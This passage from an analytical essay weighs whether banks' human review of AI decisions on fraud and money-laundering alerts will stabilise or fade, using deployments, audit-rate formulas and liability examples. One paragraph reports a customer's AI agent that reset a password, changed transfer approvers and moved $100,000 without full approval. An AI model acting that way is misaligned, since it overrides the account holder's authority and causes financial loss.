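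Starling has not published how many of the agent's decisions people review, how many alerts it handles or how many of those alerts are false. The deployment therefore shows that a bank is willing to let AI make these decisions, but not that the decisions are good or that AI has replaced the analysts. The missing figures matter more because Britain's financial regulator fined Starling about €34 million in 2024 over its financial crime controls. Among other failings, the bank had no formal method for testing and calibrating its screening systems.

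Amalgamated Bank in the United States is deploying an agent with a more cautious design, in which an analyst must confirm every case before it closes, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). The financial technology company FIS built the agent on Anthropic's Claude models. The Canadian bank BMO was also developing the tool in May, with investigators keeping the authority to decide, according to The Paypers' *FIS and Anthropic launch Financial Crimes AI Agent*.

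Amalgamated expects the agent to cut the time for a first review of an alert by more than 90%. That projection suggests a larger change than the confirmation rule implies. FIS cites research that analysts spend 40% to 60% of their investigation time assembling data. If that holds at Amalgamated, an agent that only assembled data could save at most 60%. To save 90%, it would also have to do much of the analysis, leaving the analyst to confirm a conclusion the agent had largely reached. The review rate would stay at 100% even as a 30-minute review shrank to three minutes.

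The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* reports a lower estimate from the consultancy McKinsey, a 30% to 50% reduction in human effort. Hans-Georg Beyer, Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer, says in McKinsey's report that "all judgments remain with our team". McKinsey also expects that 30% to 50% of a bank's AI agents may have to work on quality assurance and traceability, so much of the growth in review may come from agents checking other agents' work.

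None of these accounts compares the AI's decisions with people's on the same alerts. McKinsey reports that AI-written reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against a checklist, but a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. For now, people at the banks spend less time on review, which supports the transitional view, but they still formally make the decisions, which supports the stable view. In content moderation, formal authority has also started to move to AI, with Meta's language models reportedly replacing about half of human review requests.

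### How review can fall too far

A firm loses nothing by ending review that no longer improves its decisions, but reducing review can itself make reviewers less useful. Suppose the reviewer in the cost example gets fewer cases and, from lack of practice, now catches only 70% of frauds and passes 90% of legitimate payments. The range of fraud probabilities worth sending to this reviewer narrows to 0.056 to 0.333, which leaves even less practice. If the rates then fall to 60% and 85%, the range narrows to 0.079 to 0.263. Each reduction is correct given the reviewers' skill at the time, yet the firm may end up with less review than it would have chosen at the start.

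These declines are hypothetical, and training on closed cases could prevent them. The evidence on how AI affects professional training is mostly anecdotal. Ide and Talamàs cite research in which junior investment bankers grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that used to involve them. They also cite a survey of lawyers in which automation let juniors move on to more complex work. Their model takes each person's knowledge as given, so it can't show where new solvers will come from if AI handles the routine cases people used to learn from.

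Fewer reviews also produce fewer labels, so errors become harder to see. How much review a firm needs for learning depends on whether conditions keep changing. The method proposed by Saketos and colleagues treats the software as unreliable until enough reviews come back, and it assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Their formula requires about 126 correct answers in a row at one confidence level before that level counts as 90% accurate over a run of 50,000 questions, and 173 over five million. A hundred times as many questions therefore requires only 47 more reviews at that level, so if accuracy doesn't change, the share of cases reviewed for learning falls almost to zero.

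In a changing world, audits have to continue. Deng's allowance for change is the largest assumed daily rise in the error rate, L, times the average age of the audits. A firm that does few audits has to look further back to collect enough of them, so its evidence is older. Let k be the number of audits a day and α the highest acceptable error rate. Supporting an error rate of a takes about 3/a clean audits, whose average age is 3/(2ka) days. The firm therefore needs

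a + 3L/(2ka) ≤ α.

Some value of a satisfies this only if

k ≥ 6L/α².

If the limit is 2% and the error rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day, the firm needs at least three audits a day. With only one a day, waiting longer doesn't help, because the evidence goes out of date faster than it accumulates. If the limit is 0.5%, the firm needs at least 48 a day. A real firm would need more, since this calculation ignores delayed outcomes and assumes that no audit finds an error.

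The minimum number of audits doesn't depend on how many cases the software decides. Three audits a day cover 0.3% of 1,000 daily cases and 0.003% of 100,000. The number of cases people review could therefore settle at a stable level while the share they review falls toward zero as volume grows.

These audits don't necessarily require people, since software can count cardholders' disputes. But audits of money-laundering work and content moderation require a judgment on each case, and a machine auditor may miss the same problems as the system it audits.

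### Criminals who adapt and banks that are liable

Thieves look for whatever the model approves, which raises L. If they could make the error rate rise five times as fast, the minimum in the first example would go from three audits a day to 15. They may also keep inventing frauds that the model has never seen. If a new type appears every month and the model needs 200 reviewed examples to recognize it, people will have to review at least 200 cases a month indefinitely. If better models need only 20 examples, the minimum falls to 20. Thieves will keep human review at a stable level only if they invent new methods at least as fast as models get better at learning from a few examples.

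In some new cases, a customer's own AI agent moves the money instead of a thief. The law firm Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) describes an agent that reset a password, changed which accounts could approve transfers and moved $100,000 out without the customer's full approval. Banks have few past examples of such cases, and it may not be clear who is responsible for the loss, so people will probably have to decide them until the rules are settled.

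Jones Walker also warns that banks can't hand responsibility for compliance to technology. But a bank is liable for its software's mistakes as well as its employees', so liability alone doesn't guarantee a human role. Higher penalties make errors more expensive and so widen the review band, but a machine could review the cases in it. Higher penalties preserve human review only if a person's involvement reduces the penalty or the law requires a person to answer for the decision.

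Suppose one decision in 1,000 leads to a penalty, and a reviewer's signature reduces that penalty by $10,000. The signature then saves an average of $10 per decision, so a review that costs $4 is worth paying for even if the reviewer never changes a decision. Liability could therefore keep people employed as reviewers long after they have stopped improving the results.

### Observations that would separate the two views

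The two views predict different things about firms whose volume and stakes stay roughly the same.

| Observation | Stable view | Transitional view |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews after several improvements to the model | Level off above zero | Keep falling |
| Disagreements between people and the machine reviewer | People remain right often enough to pay for themselves | People's advantage disappears |
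| Human time per reviewed case | Holds steady or rises as easy cases leave the queue | Falls until people only confirm |
| Human reviews after each new type of fraud | Return to about the same level | Settle at a lower level each time |
| Human reviews after a legal requirement ends | Change little | Fall sharply |

Britain's looser rules on automated decisions could provide evidence for the last row of the table. Lenders there that had people review decisions only because the law required it can now be expected to stop.

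A fall in human review would not prove the transitional view correct, because a firm might have cut too far. The firm could test this by keeping a small team of reviewers in regular practice and sending it a random share of cases, including some that the machine reviewer now decides alone. If the improvement in decisions was worth more than the team cost, the firm should restore some of the review it had cut. If reviewers without that practice did worse than the team on the same kinds of case, lost skill would be a likely reason.

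The most direct test of whether human review is worth its cost is how often the person is right when a person and a machine reviewer disagree. The person usually has to be right well over half the time. Suppose they disagree on 5% of cases, each error costs $200 and each human review costs $4. If the person is right in 60% of the disagreements, following the person's decision saves an average of $2 per case, which is less than the review costs. The person has to be right in more than 70% of them for the review to save money. Where outcomes eventually become known, a bank could calculate every year how often its reviewers were right in disagreements over each type of alert.
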